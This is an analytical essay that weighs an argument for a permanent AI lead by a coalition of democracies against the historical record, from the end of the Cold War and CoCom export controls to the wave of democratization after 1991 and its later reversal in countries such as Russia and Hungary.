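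Fuhrmann and Miller may disagree less than they seem to. Only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, so civilian nuclear help could have raised the chance of a bomb substantially and still left it small. In AI, a coalition that shares new medicines, or sells access to models running on its own computers, gives away much less than one that exports chips or the models themselves. It also keeps the leverage Miller describes. But these offers will appeal less to governments that worry about being cut off, and the coalition most needs to win over the most worried governments.

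The best evidence for Amodei's analogy came later, with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Five countries kept their nuclear weapons for the time being and promised to work toward disarmament. The other members gave up the right to build them and got access to civilian technology in return. Nearly every country in the world has accepted this unequal deal, so most countries might conceivably accept one about AI. But India, Pakistan and Israel, which all had dangerous neighbours, never signed, and North Korea signed, cheated and left. The treaty therefore shows that a coalition can win over most of the world, but the coalition's main rival, the Soviet Union, accepted the terms because it was one of the five countries that kept their weapons.

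### Why Moscow gave up the contest

Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985. In December 1987 he agreed to destroy all of his country's medium-range land-based missiles, more than twice as many as the Americans destroyed. A year later he announced that he would cut the army by half a million men. He withdrew from Afghanistan, let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall, and in 1990 accepted a united Germany inside NATO. The Soviet Union had given up most of its contest with the United States well before it broke apart.

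In their winter 2000–01 article *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth make the best-known case that the Soviet Union had little choice. Soviet growth had been slowing since the 1970s, and the country was falling further behind the West. Its armed forces took perhaps 15 to 20 percent of national output, about three times the American share, and it was subsidising a string of poor allies. It was also hurt by changes in production, as Western and Japanese companies increasingly spread their research and manufacturing across many countries, especially in high technology, where no single country could easily afford to do everything. The Soviet bloc was outside these networks, so it had to try to do everything itself.

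Some Soviet generals saw the problem before Gorbachev took over. In 1983 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the general staff, told the American journalist Leslie Gelb that modern military power depended on computers, and that his ministry did not have one in every office. He thought his country could not catch up without an economic revolution, and wondered whether it could have one without a political revolution. Brooks and Wohlforth emphasize such people. They argue that Gorbachev's ideas cannot have been the main cause of the Soviet retreat if even conservatives who disliked those ideas went along with much of it because they had no better plan.

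The strongest historical support for Amodei's strategy is that a technological gap convinced at least some of the adversary's soldiers that they were losing.

Robert English disagreed in a 2002 reply, *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*. He traced Gorbachev's "new thinking" to scholars and officials who had spent decades reading Western work and meeting Western colleagues. They had come to believe that the Soviet Union frightened other countries and would be safer if it stopped. On this view, economic decline gave these people their chance, but a different leader could have responded by tightening discipline at home and keeping Soviet control abroad. The timing supports his argument, because the economy was stagnant but not collapsing in 1985, and the worst of the crisis came after Gorbachev's reforms had disrupted central planning. Yuri Andropov, who led the country from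 1982 to 1984, also knew about its economic troubles, yet his negotiators walked out of the missile talks.

North Korea is another reason to doubt that decline is enough. It was far poorer and more isolated than the Soviet Union, and famine killed hundreds of thousands of its people in the 1990s. Yet its government stayed in power and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

Economic decline and Gorbachev's ideas explain only part of why the Soviet Union ceased to exist. Mark Beissinger's *Nationalist Mobilization and the Collapse of the Soviet State* (2002) puts much more weight on the national movements inside it. Gorbachev's reforms allowed people to protest, and each success encouraged the next group to try. Estonia's parliament declared its laws superior to Moscow's in November 1988. In August 1989, as many as two million people formed a human chain across the three Baltic republics, and Lithuania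 declared independence in March 1990. Western governments did not plan this and were nervous about it. On August 1, 1991, President George H. W. Bush told Ukraine's parliament that Americans would not help people who promoted "suicidal nationalism", but Ukrainians voted to leave four months later.

The West offered Gorbachev surprisingly little. West Germany agreed to pay 12 billion marks, and lend another 3 billion without interest, in connection with the withdrawal of Soviet troops from eastern Germany. When Gorbachev asked the leading industrial countries for much more help in July 1991, they gave him mostly advice. He seems to have hoped that a reformed Soviet Union would become a respected partner of the West, but the country dissolved by the end of the year.

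### What did technology denial contribute?

Some of the Soviet Union's isolation was deliberate Western policy. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which came to include Japan and nearly all of NATO. Its members kept common lists of goods they would not sell to communist countries without one another's consent. Besides weapons, the lists covered civilian goods with military uses, such as advanced computers and machine tools. CoCom is the obvious precedent for today's controls on AI chips.

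CoCom made Soviet technology more expensive and probably worse, but the Soviets still got Western technology illegally. In the early 1980s a KGB officer gave French intelligence thousands of documents about a huge Soviet effort to steal it. Around the same time, a Japanese company and a Norwegian one illegally sold the Soviets equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. But theft helped only so much, because a country that copies last decade's machines tends to stay behind. Soviet planners had decided in the late 1960s to copy an IBM computer line instead of developing their own designs.

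The Soviet Union did much of the damage itself. Factory managers had to meet production targets and had little to gain from trying something new. The government did not allow joint ventures with Western companies on Soviet soil until 1987, and it feared what its citizens might do with photocopiers and computers. Even without CoCom, the country would still have been mostly outside the production networks that Brooks and Wohlforth describe. It is hard to say how much better it would have done, but the controls seem to have worsened its problems rather than caused them.

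The controls also worked slowly. While CoCom was in force, the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb, launched the first satellite and caught up with the United States in nuclear missiles. Gorbachev came to power 36 years after the controls began. Controls may work faster on AI, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. But they would have to work far faster to turn a lead of one or two years into a surrender.

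### China is not the Soviet Union of 1985

The pressures that Brooks and Wohlforth describe are mostly missing in China. Its economy is nearly two-thirds the size of America's at market exchange rates, and larger than America's after adjusting for prices. The Soviet economy was perhaps half the size of America's at best. Most outside estimates put China's military spending at around 2 percent of output or less, so it can afford to compete for a long time, and it has no bloc of dependent allies to subsidise. It also makes about 30 percent of the world's manufactured goods, which puts it at the centre of the production networks that the Soviet Union was shut out of. Isolating China would therefore be costly for the countries that did it.

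China is also less likely to break up than the Soviet Union was. Ethnic Russians were about half of the Soviet population, and the other large nationalities had republics with their own parliaments and, on paper, the right to secede. Over 90 percent of China's people are Han Chinese, and its constitution gives no region a right to leave.

Russia today is a better match for the isolated adversary in Amodei's plan. Its economy is less than a tenth the size of America's, and Western governments have tried to cut it off from advanced technology since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. But it kept fighting for years with the help of Chinese machine tools and electronics, which shows how hard it is to isolate an adversary when a much richer one is willing to trade with it.

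Chips are the main exception, because China still depends on foreign technology for the most advanced ones. If AI becomes as powerful as Amodei expects, falling behind in it could matter more than all of China's strengths. China's leaders might then face the choice that Ogarkov foresaw.

But today's rivals know how the bargain turned out for the Soviet Union. In a December 2012 speech to party officials, which later leaked, Xi Jinping asked why the Soviet Communist Party had fallen. He blamed a loss of conviction and complained that nobody had been man enough to resist. Gorbachev could believe that he would keep his country if he gave up the contest with the West, but Xi would need a much better guarantee.

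## Did Western supremacy cause the spread of democracy after 1991?

If an adversary gives up, the winners stay on top, and Amodei hopes that democracy will then also spread, as it did in the 1990s. The West had no serious rival in that decade, and its supremacy deserves some of the credit. But much of the wave began before 1991, and Western power helped later transitions mainly through money and membership in Western organizations, with military force playing a minor role.

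### How far democracy spread, and when

Freedom House counted 69 electoral democracies at the end of 1989, or 41 percent of the world's countries. It counted 123, or 64 percent, at the peak in the mid-2000s. The share of people living in countries it rated Free rose much less, from 39 to 46 percent, because India was already a democracy and China never became one. By V-Dem's figures, about half the world's population lived in democracies at the peak, around 2010, and a little over 40 countries were liberal democracies.

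Many of the new democracies were rather shallow. Levitsky and Way (2015) compared several democracy ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. In 1990, the average country scored 0.53 on both the Freedom House and Polity indices. By 2000, the average was 0.59 on Freedom House and 0.65 on Polity, a modest improvement for a decade in which the number of democracies grew by more than half. Polity mainly measures how countries choose and restrain their leaders, while Freedom House gives more weight to civil liberties, so elections probably improved more than rights did.

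Much of this growth came before the Soviet Union collapsed. Portuguese officers overthrew a dictatorship in 1974, the Greek junta fell the same year, and Spain held free elections in 1977. Elected civilians then replaced soldiers in most of South America, from Ecuador in 1979 to Chile in 1990. Crowds and mutinous troops drove Ferdinand Marcos out of the Philippines in 1986. A year later South Korea's rulers conceded a free presidential election and Taiwan lifted martial law. Poland's communists lost a partly free election in June 1989, and neighbouring communist governments began to fall within months. The political scientist Larry Diamond counted 39 democracies in 1974 and 76 at the end of 1990.

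Carles Boix of Princeton dates the growth later. In *Democracy, Development, and the International System* (2011), he reports that democracies made up between 30 and 40 percent of countries from 1960 to 1990, and almost two-thirds by 2000. The share stayed flat before 1990 partly because dozens of colonies became independent in those decades, mostly under authoritarian governments. So Western supremacy might have caused about half of the wave or nearly all of it, depending on whose count is used and when it starts.

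Western supremacy is a poor explanation of the democratic transitions of 1989. When Poles voted that June, the United States was not yet the only superpower, and the Soviet Union still had tens of thousands of troops in Poland. Poles could vote because Gorbachev had decided not to use those troops.

Freedom House counted about 90 democracies at the end of 1991 and about 114 at the end of 1994. The count rose by only about nine over the next decade, when American power was at its height. If dominance by itself kept producing democracies, one would expect a larger increase in those years, although the remaining autocracies may have been harder to democratize.

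### Why waves follow shocks

This pattern fits well with the theory of Seva Gunitsky, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, that democracy spreads in bursts after "hegemonic shocks", when one leading power suddenly rises or falls. He finds four in the twentieth century: the First World War, the Great Depression, the Second World War and the Soviet collapse. The rising power need not be a democracy. Fascism spread in the 1930s, when the Depression had discredited the United States and Germany seemed to be recovering, and communism spread after the Soviet victory in 1945.

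In *Aftershocks* (2017), Gunitsky describes three ways in which a shock changes governments elsewhere. The first is coercion. Just after a victory, a great power can occupy other countries more cheaply and with less objection, as the Soviet Union did in Eastern Europe. The second is inducement. The victor has more trade, aid and diplomatic support to offer, while the loser has less. The Soviet collapse, for example, cut off patronage that had helped several African dictators stay in office. The third is emulation. People abroad cannot easily tell which system works better until one fails under pressure, and then they copy the survivor.

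Gunitsky (2014) tested the theory in *From Shocks to Waves*, using data on countries from 1900 to 2000. He found that countries tended to become more democratic after the United States gained a larger share of the power held by the leading states, even after he accounted for each country's wealth, economic growth, political history and neighbours. In a supplement, *Robustness Checks*, he replaced his index of national power with economic output and got a statistically significant result in five of six versions. When the Soviet share of power grew, countries tended to become less democratic.

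These tests use about 7,000 observations, each one a country in a particular year, but that number is misleading because American power is the same for every country in a given year. It therefore has at most a hundred different values, and the biggest changes come from a few great upheavals. Gunitsky developed the theory with those same upheavals in mind. The statistics support his claim that something happened to many countries at once, but they can't easily separate the effect of American power from the effects of everything else that changed in 1918, 1945 or 1991.

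The Soviet collapse is a particularly difficult case for Gunitsky's theory. In a discussion of his book (Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues 2019, *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22*), the reviewer Kyle Lascurettes looked up the Soviet Union's score on Gunitsky's own index of power. It was higher than America's in the mid-1980s and fell only slightly until 1988. The steepest drop came between 1990 and 1992, after Eastern Europe had abandoned communism. Lascurettes concluded that the change of governments may have caused much of the shift in power, whereas in the theory, the shift has to come first. Gunitsky replied that he could accept that Soviet reforms caused the shock, because he wanted to explain its effects on other countries. This seems a good answer for Africa, but a weaker one for Eastern Europe, because losing the region was a large part of the Soviet Union's loss of power.

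In the working paper *From the Spring of Nations to the Arab Spring* (2014), Gunitsky himself treats the change in Soviet foreign policy as the trigger for the events of 1989 and does not give the United States the leading role. He says protesters in one country then encouraged those in the next, and he compares the region to a row of dominoes on a table that has started to shake.

Gunitsky also expects every democratic wave to roll back in part, for much the same reasons that it spreads. Just after a shock, the pressure to democratize is so strong that even countries with poor prospects for democracy do it. He calls this "democratic overstretch" and compares it to a stock market bubble. Then foreign powers lose interest, the broad coalitions that brought down dictators fall apart, rulers learn how to manage elections, and people who expected quick success in their own country find it harder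 than it looked. After the First World War, nearly all of the new democracies failed. Some of the failures that followed 1991 had already happened when Gunitsky wrote, so his theory did not forecast them, but it does explain why they were likely.

Gunitsky's theory implies that an eternal 1991 would not keep spreading democracy. In the theory, democracy spreads when power shifts, and a permanent lead involves only one shift. After that, the pressure on other countries to democratize would fade, even if the leader stayed as far ahead as before.

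### What a democracy does without a rival

Boix is more encouraging, because he thinks the effect could last as long as the supremacy does. He argues that democratic great powers generally prefer other countries to be democratic, but worry about losing allies. Voters in an allied country may choose a government that changes sides, and a poor, divided country may have a revolution. During the Cold War the Soviet Union was ready to support such governments, so the United States often preferred a friendly dictator. It was more willing to risk democracy in countries that had become richer and looked more stable. In South Korea, for instance, it accepted military rule in 1980 but strongly supported the transition in 1987. Once the Soviet Union was gone, the United States had much less to fear from elections in other countries.

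Boix tested this with data on all sovereign countries from 1820 to 2000. He classified each period by whether the great powers were democracies and whether they were divided into ideological camps. When all the great powers were democracies (1918–1932 and 1991–2000, by his dating), a given rise in income went with about 1.7 times as large a rise in democracy as during the Cold War. In the early nineteenth century, when an alliance of European monarchies was putting down liberal revolts, richer countries were no more likely to be democratic. He also found that an alliance with the United States normally made a democracy less likely to break down, but during the Cold War it made a breakdown more likely.

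The Cold War may have held back countries that were otherwise ready for democracy. Fewer than half of countries with incomes above $3,000 a head (in 1996 prices) were democracies during the Cold War, compared with about 60 percent soon after it. If the Cold War did hold countries back, part of the 1990s wave consisted of delayed transitions, which would also help explain why the wave slowed so quickly.

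However, Boix has only two democratic periods to compare. The first ended in the 1930s, and his data stop before the outcome of the second was clear. The United States also kept supporting authoritarian governments in the Middle East after 1991. Boix attributes this to the region's strategic value and the weakness of its liberal oppositions, but it means that even a democracy with no rival does not always support democracy abroad.

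More importantly, Boix's argument applies only if the rival is gone, or at least unable to sponsor other governments. If Amodei's coalition only limited China's power, China would still have money and technology to offer, and the democracies would again have reasons to overlook a friendly dictator's faults.

### Elections for aid

Coups are a good place to look for Western influence because the new rulers have to decide whether to hold elections, and foreign governments have time to try to sway them. *Electoral Reversals* (Goemans and Marinov 2011), an early version of an article published in 2014, presents data on successful coups since 1960. A quarter of the 167 coups between 1960 and 1990 led to competitive elections within five years, compared with 74 percent of the 43 coups between 1991 and 2004. The Monkey Cage's *Coups and Democracy* (2012) describes a later version of the research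 and puts the share after 1991 at two-thirds, which is still a large increase.

Goemans and Marinov think the main reason was aid. From 1991 the European Union was committed to punishing coups, and an American law later required the president to suspend aid after one. Before 1991, a coup made no difference on average to how much Western aid a country received, but after 1991 aid fell by about 20 percent following a coup. In Niger, where aid paid for about 80 percent of the government's operating budget, the officer who took power in 1999 quickly promised the European Union an election and asked for money, and Niger voted that year.

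The statistics also support this. Before 1991, coup leaders who depended heavily on Western aid were no quicker to hold elections than other coup leaders. From 1991 to 2001, moving from very low to very high dependence raised the chance of an election in a given year from 12 to 30 percent. Coups also became rarer, perhaps because there is less point in seizing power if one soon has to risk losing it in an election.

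Aid started to matter only after the Cold War because coup leaders who refused Western terms no longer had another donor to ask. Goemans (2014), in *A coup for democracy?*, points out that Soviet aid more or less vanished at that moment. The West could therefore gain this influence without becoming much richer or stronger.

The evidence on how much democracy this produced is mixed. An article on the blog of Oxford University Press (2016) reports that countries gained on average less than one point on Polity's 21-point scale in the five years after a coup, and that most ended up with some form of autocracy. Goemans and Marinov found more encouraging results for the elections themselves. The coup's leader was out of power afterwards in about three-quarters of cases, and observers approved of 82 percent of the elections they monitored. Both findings could be right, because a country can hold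 one fair election and still be an autocracy a few years later. The average gain is also a harsh measure, because some coups overthrew elected governments, and a full return to democracy in those countries would count as no gain.

The evidence on aid to Africa is similar. An earlier study found that aid slightly improved democracy in sub-Saharan Africa between 1975 and 1997. Dunning (2004), in *Conditioning the Effects of Aid*, reanalyzed its data and found the effect only in the years after the Cold War. He argues that during the Cold War, rulers did not believe donors who threatened to cut off aid, because the donors feared losing them to the other side. *Aid Is Not Oil* (2015) covers 1973 to 2010 and finds that, on average, aid helped autocracies resist democratic change only during the Cold War. Afterwards, rulers of strategically important countries could still use it that way.

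Donors' supervision of aid may also have helped spread democracy. *Did aid promote democracy* (2015) argues that closer monitoring in Africa left rulers with less money to buy support, so they had to give their opponents political rights instead.

Kenya shows both the strength and the limits of this pressure. In November 1991 foreign donors suspended new aid, and within weeks President Daniel arap Moi agreed to legalize opposition parties. He then won the next two elections against a divided opposition and stayed in office until 2002. Donors could see whether more than one party was on the ballot, but making the contest fair was much harder, and they didn't always try.

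### Ties and membership

Levitsky and Way distinguish between leverage and linkage to explain why similar pressure had such different results. Leverage is how vulnerable a government is to Western pressure, and linkage is the density of a country's ties to the West through trade, travel, education, migration, media and organisations. A government with few ties can often satisfy donors by holding an election and cheat in ways the donors don't see. In a country with many ties, Western journalists and activists are more likely to notice cheating, and more citizens have jobs, relatives or savings that depend on good relations with the West.

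Levitsky and Way, in *Competitive Authoritarianism* (2010), followed 35 countries that in the early 1990s held real elections under conditions that heavily favoured the government. According to *Between Authoritarianism and Democracy*, a review of the book, fifteen became democracies, nineteen stayed as they were, and Russia became fully authoritarian. Linkage, meaning a country's ties to the West, made the biggest difference. On the book's linkage index, which runs from 0 to 1, Guyana scores highest at 0.97 and Tanzania scores 0. All the African countries score low, which may be why so many of them held elections under pressure from donors without becoming democracies. Where ties were weak, the outcome depended more on whether the ruling party and the state were strong enough to hold off the opposition.

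A country's ties to the West depend partly on geography, and Western governments cannot create them quickly. The effect of these ties is also hard to separate from that of other advantages, because countries close to the United States or Western Europe were often richer and had more experience of elections. Those advantages probably explain some of the democratization attributed to Western ties.

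The European Union had both kinds of influence in Central Europe, and it could offer membership, which was much better than aid. In June 1993 its leaders promised that the region's countries could join if they met certain conditions, among them stable democratic institutions, the rule of law and protection of minorities. Members would get access to a huge market, large subsidies, and a vote on the Union's rules.

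Slovakia is the standard example. Its prime minister, Vladimír Mečiar, bullied the opposition and the press, and in 1997 the European Commission found that Slovakia was the only applicant to fail the political conditions. Opposition parties and civic groups made this an issue in the 1998 election. Mečiar's party narrowly came first but could not find enough allies to govern. The new government caught up with the other applicants, and Slovakia joined the EU in 2004 along with Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic.

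Frank Schimmelfennig and Hanno Scholtz looked for the same effect in data from 1988 to 2004 on 36 countries around the European Union. Their 2008 study, *EU Democracy Promotion in the European Neighbourhood*, found that the Union's conditions strongly favoured democracy when it credibly offered membership in return. Lesser rewards, such as aid and trade agreements, worked much less reliably. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the Union made its best offer to countries that already had good prospects. Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia had replaced their communist governments by 1990, three years before they received the promise of membership. The promise cannot have caused those transitions, though it gave politicians a strong reason not to undo them. It probably made a bigger difference in Slovakia and Romania, where democracy's prospects were less certain.

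### Causes at home

Most dictators who fell in these decades were already in trouble at home. Argentina's generals had lost the Falklands War and wrecked the economy before they allowed an election in 1983. Poland's communists negotiated with the opposition in 1989 because of strikes and an economic crisis they couldn't solve alone. By 1989, Benin's government could no longer pay its employees. After months of strikes and protests, President Mathieu Kérékou had to accept a national conference that took over most of his powers, and he lost the election in 1991. In Indonesia, Suharto had ruled for three decades when a financial crisis destroyed most of the currency's value. Riots followed, his allies deserted him, and he resigned in May 1998.

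Splits inside the regime mattered in nearly all of these cases, because protesters rarely defeat an army that is willing to keep shooting. Chinese protesters faced such an army in June 1989 and lost, on the same day that Poland voted.

The former Soviet republics are unusually good to compare because they all went through the same shock in the same year. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania became stable democracies, while Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan went almost directly from communist rule to personal dictatorship. Western power was equally overwhelming in both places, so it cannot explain the difference. Michael McFaul, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that democracy emerged where democrats had a clear domestic advantage over the old rulers, and dictatorship where the old rulers had the advantage. But he doesn't think domestic politics explains everything, and *The Missing Variable* uses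 the international system to explain why transitions from communism looked so unlike the earlier ones in southern Europe and Latin America.

Domestic and foreign causes are hard to separate. Benin's government was bankrupt partly because of its own mismanagement, but France, its main donor, also pressed it to reform. The end of the Cold War weakened client governments on both sides, and their opponents took advantage. Marxist governments like Benin's could no longer hope for much help from Moscow, and anti-communist dictators like Mobutu Sese Seko in Zaire lost much of their value to Washington.

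In *The New Competitive Authoritarianism* (2020), Levitsky and Way explain the roles of outside pressure and domestic conditions in a way that seems about right. Outside pressure made open dictatorship too hard to sustain for nearly every country without nuclear weapons, oil or a vast domestic market. Countries with reasonably good conditions at home, such as Mexico, Poland, South Africa and Taiwan, generally became democracies, while many others held elections without becoming democratic.

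### Which kind of supremacy helped?

Nobody has worked out how much of the wave unipolarity caused, and the evidence is probably too tangled for a precise figure. Unipolarity cannot explain the transitions in southern Europe and most of Latin America, or the first ones in East Asia, because they began before it. In Eastern Europe, Soviet retreat made the revolutions possible, and the European Union then helped to secure the results. Unipolarity explains much more about Africa and other poor regions, where dozens of governments that depended on Western money allowed opposition parties within a few years. Democracy was also weakest in these regions.

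Military superiority did little to spread democracy directly. American troops removed Panama's dictator, Manuel Noriega, in December 1989. In 1994 Haiti's military rulers agreed to leave when an American invasion force was already on its way, and the elected president returned. Both were small countries close to the United States. The far larger attempts in Afghanistan and Iraq after 2001 did not produce stable democracies. In the discussion with Hyde and colleagues, Gunitsky suggests that the United States made so few attempts in the 1990s because it faced few threats. It could do almost anything it liked, but it had little reason to take over other countries and rebuild them.

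Military strength did have some indirect effects. Central European countries were eager to join NATO, which expected new members to be democracies with civilian control of their armies. It admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1999. The arms race had also added to the economic strain on the Soviet Union. But by the 1990s the West had influence mostly because it was the only source of large-scale aid and controlled entry to the organizations that other countries wanted to join.

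This record suggests that Amodei's incentives would work better than his pressure, and that offering membership works better than handing out benefits. His 2026 plan for a growing coalition looks much like the European Union's approach. But the European Union asked its applicants for free elections and independent courts, and gave them a vote in its decisions in return. Amodei's conditions are mostly about AI, and he has not said how much influence new members would have over the coalition's decisions.

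## Why did the spread of democracy stop and go into reverse?

Democracy had more or less stopped spreading by the mid-2000s, when no other country came close to matching the United States. This is a problem for the idea of an eternal 1991, because the advantage that Amodei hopes to make permanent was still in place then. It is harder to say how far democracy has declined since, and even the people who run V-Dem disagree.

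### The decline in numbers

Nord and colleagues count 44 countries that were autocratizing in 2025, meaning their democratic qualities were declining substantially, up from 12 in 2005. The number becoming more democratic fell from 27 to 18 over the same period. Twenty-eight of the 44 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those no longer are. About 74 percent of the world's people now live in autocracies, up from 50 percent in 2005, while the share in liberal democracies has fallen from 17 to 7 percent.

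According to Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026), 21 percent of people live in countries rated Free, down from 46 percent two decades ago.

India accounts for most of the change in both sets of population figures, because it has about 18 percent of the world's people and both organisations have moved it down a category. If every country counts equally, the change is much smaller. Freedom House rated 46 percent of countries Free in 2005 and 45 percent in 2025, and 76 of the 87 countries that were Free in 2005 stayed Free throughout. Most of the decline was among the 59 countries rated Partly Free in 2005, of which 19 have dropped to Not Free and only 9 have become Free.

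The two organisations agree that the United States has become less democratic, but V-Dem thinks the fall has been much steeper. On its liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, the American score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, about its level in 1965. The drop in 2025 was the largest in one year since the American series began in 1789, and moved the country from 20th in the world to 51st. The main reason is that Congress did much less to restrain the president. President Trump signed 225 executive orders that year, while Congress passed 49 laws, most of them minor. V-Dem rates elections only in the years they take place, so its electoral scores for 2025 still reflect the 2024 vote, which it considered free and fair.

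Freedom House cut the United States' score by 3 points for 2025. The country has lost 12 points since 2005, under presidents of both parties, and its score of 81 is now the same as South Africa's. The European Union average is 90.

### How much of the decline is real?

Both organisations depend on the judgments of experts, who can all make the same mistake. Someone who has read for years that democracy is dying might mark a country down for things that would have seemed minor in 2000. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng instead looked at facts that need less interpretation, such as how often ruling parties lose elections and how many journalists are killed. They found little evidence that democracy had declined worldwide over the previous decade. They suggested that either the experts had become too gloomy or leaders were now undermining democracy in subtler ways that simple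 counts don't capture.

V-Dem researchers replied that they had tested their experts for a "bad-vibes bias" and found no sign of one. They also argued that supposedly objective data involve hidden judgments, such as whether an opposition party is genuine. Freedom House's reply, *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, attributed the disagreement to the range of indicators each side used. This seems at least partly right, since a count of murdered journalists won't change when a government ruins a newspaper by taking away its advertising.

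In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues tried to settle the matter by predicting the experts' ratings from easily observable facts alone. They found a decline, but a smaller and later one than some of the original ratings had shown.

The two sides have moved closer together. Little and Meng explained in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that they had wanted to provoke a debate rather than give a definitive answer. In 2026, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators, including John Gerring, wrote a commentary at the back of V-Dem's own report calling some of its conclusions overstated. They objected to the emphasis on population-weighted averages, which a few huge countries can drive, and pointed out that 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change in their liberal democracy score in 2025.

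The four investigators still think the decline is real. In their account, freedom of expression and freedom to organise fell first, usually because elected leaders attacked them. More recently, coups in places like Mali, Niger and Myanmar have removed elected governments. Where countries still hold elections, the quality of those elections has on average stayed about the same over the past decade. This may explain most of the dispute, because Little and Meng looked largely at election results and found little change, while experts who judged the freedoms around elections found a decline.

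Nobody in this debate claims that democracy has kept spreading. Even if Little and Meng are entirely right, the expansion of the 1990s leveled off.

### The timing

Democratization peaked almost immediately after the Soviet collapse. V-Dem counts 73 countries becoming more democratic in 1992 and only 18 in 2012. The table gives the high point of several other measures. It also includes the size of China's economy at market exchange rates, because China later became the main rival of the United States.

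| Measure | High point | Since then | China's economy that year, as a share of America's |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem's average score, weighted by economic output | 2000 | down 36% | 12% |
| V-Dem's average score, weighted by population | 2003 | down 30% | 14% |
| Freedom House's last year with more gains than declines | 2005 | 20 years of net decline | 18% |
| V-Dem's number of liberal democracies | 2009 | from 45 to 31 | 35% |
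| V-Dem's average score, with all countries equal | 2012 | down 10% | 52% |
| V-Dem's number of democracies | 2016 | from 95 to 87 | 60% |

The first row is a little misleading because it is an average weighted by economic output. That average falls when China's economy grows, even if no government changes, so the peak in 2000 partly reflects the rise of China.

The other early dates are harder to explain away. In 2005 China's economy was less than a fifth the size of America's, and Russia's was about 6 percent as large. Even in 2012, the United States spent more on its military than the next ten countries combined. Some of the best-known reversals had begun before 2005. Alexander Lukashenko had taken control of Belarus's parliament and courts by the end of 1996, and Freedom House downgraded Venezuela from Free to Partly Free in 1999, Hugo Chávez's first year as president.

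A large lead was therefore not enough to keep democracy spreading, though it may have limited the losses. The fall in the average country's score became statistically significant only in 2020, and the number of autocratizing countries rose from 12 in 2005 to 28 in 2015 and a record 50 in 2021, while China was catching up. A supporter of Amodei's strategy could reasonably argue that American primacy kept the losses small and that they grew as it faded. The timing fits, although much else changed in those years. But this argument would show only that primacy slows democracy's retreat, and an eternal 1991 is supposed to make democracy spread.

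### Russia: the rival that lost

A democratic Russia would have been the best possible result of 1991, because it might have ended the rivalry for good. Western governments had more influence in Moscow in the 1990s than at any time before or since. The Russian economy shrank by roughly 40 percent between 1990 and 1998, and the government needed loans from the International Monetary Fund, where the United States has the most votes.

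They used much of this influence to keep Boris Yeltsin in power. In September 1993 Yeltsin dissolved the Russian parliament, which the constitution did not allow. When armed supporters of the parliament fought back, he had tanks shell the building he had defended against the coup two years earlier. Well over a hundred people died. President Clinton supported Yeltsin, and in December Russians approved a new constitution that gave their president enormous power.

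In 1996 Yeltsin was deeply unpopular and might have lost the presidency to the Communist leader, Gennady Zyuganov. Businessmen who had acquired state companies cheaply paid for Yeltsin's campaign, and the main television channels backed him. The IMF approved a loan of about $10 billion three months before the vote. Yeltsin won the second round by 54 percent to 40.

Western leaders understandably thought this was the safer choice, since a Communist president might have ended Russian democracy himself. But a democracy has to survive the government losing an election, and no post-Soviet Russian president has ever handed power to an opponent who beat him. Yeltsin resigned on the last day of 1999 and left his powerful office to Vladimir Putin, the successor he had chosen.

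Putin removed most of the remaining limits on his power in only about five years. In 2001 the state-controlled gas company took over NTV, the main independent television channel. In 2003 the authorities arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the country's richest man, who had been funding opposition parties. A year later Putin abolished the direct election of regional governors, and Freedom House moved Russia to Not Free. Russia's Freedom House score has fallen another 23 points since 2005. Nord and colleagues no longer list Russia among the countries becoming more autocratic, because it has already become an autocracy, though they warn that it may be getting worse again.

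American power was at its height in those years, but the United States had much less influence in Russia under Putin than when Yeltsin was asking for loans. Nobody could use force against a country with thousands of nuclear weapons, and Putin needed very little from the West. The price of oil rose from about $13 a barrel in 1998 to nearly $100 in 2008, and Russia paid off its debt to the IMF early, in 2005. Its economy was growing by about 7 percent a year, and many Russians associated democracy with the poverty of the 1990s.

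### Hungary: a member of the club

Hungary is harder to explain for anyone who thinks membership in Western organisations secures democracy. In 2005, when it already belonged to NATO and the European Union, Freedom House gave it 93 points, the same as the United States.

The governing Socialists then lost the public's trust. In 2006 a leaked recording revealed that the prime minister had admitted to lying about the economy, and in 2008 the financial crisis forced Hungary to accept a rescue of about 20 billion euros from the IMF, the European Union and the World Bank. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53 percent of the vote and two-thirds of the seats, enough to rewrite the constitution without votes from other parties.

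Fidesz did this within a year. It lowered the retirement age for judges, which removed many senior ones, and cut the number of seats in parliament, which allowed it to redraw the electoral districts. Businessmen close to Orbán bought up much of the press. At the 2014 election, Fidesz got 45 percent of the vote and kept its two-thirds majority. Hungary's score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index has fallen by 0.45 since 2009, the most of any of the 44 autocratizing countries. V-Dem has classified Hungary as an electoral autocracy since 2018, and Freedom House now gives it 65 points.

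The European Union had much less power over Hungary, a member, than it had had over Slovakia, an applicant. Suspending Hungary's vote required all the other governments to agree that it was violating the Union's values, and Poland's government, which was taking control of its own courts, promised to block this. Hungary received subsidies worth several percent of its economic output in some years, and the Union did not begin freezing large sums until December 2022, twelve years after Orbán's victory. NATO has no procedure for expelling a member. Amodei's growing coalition would face the same problem if it had strict conditions for joining and no good way to enforce them afterwards.

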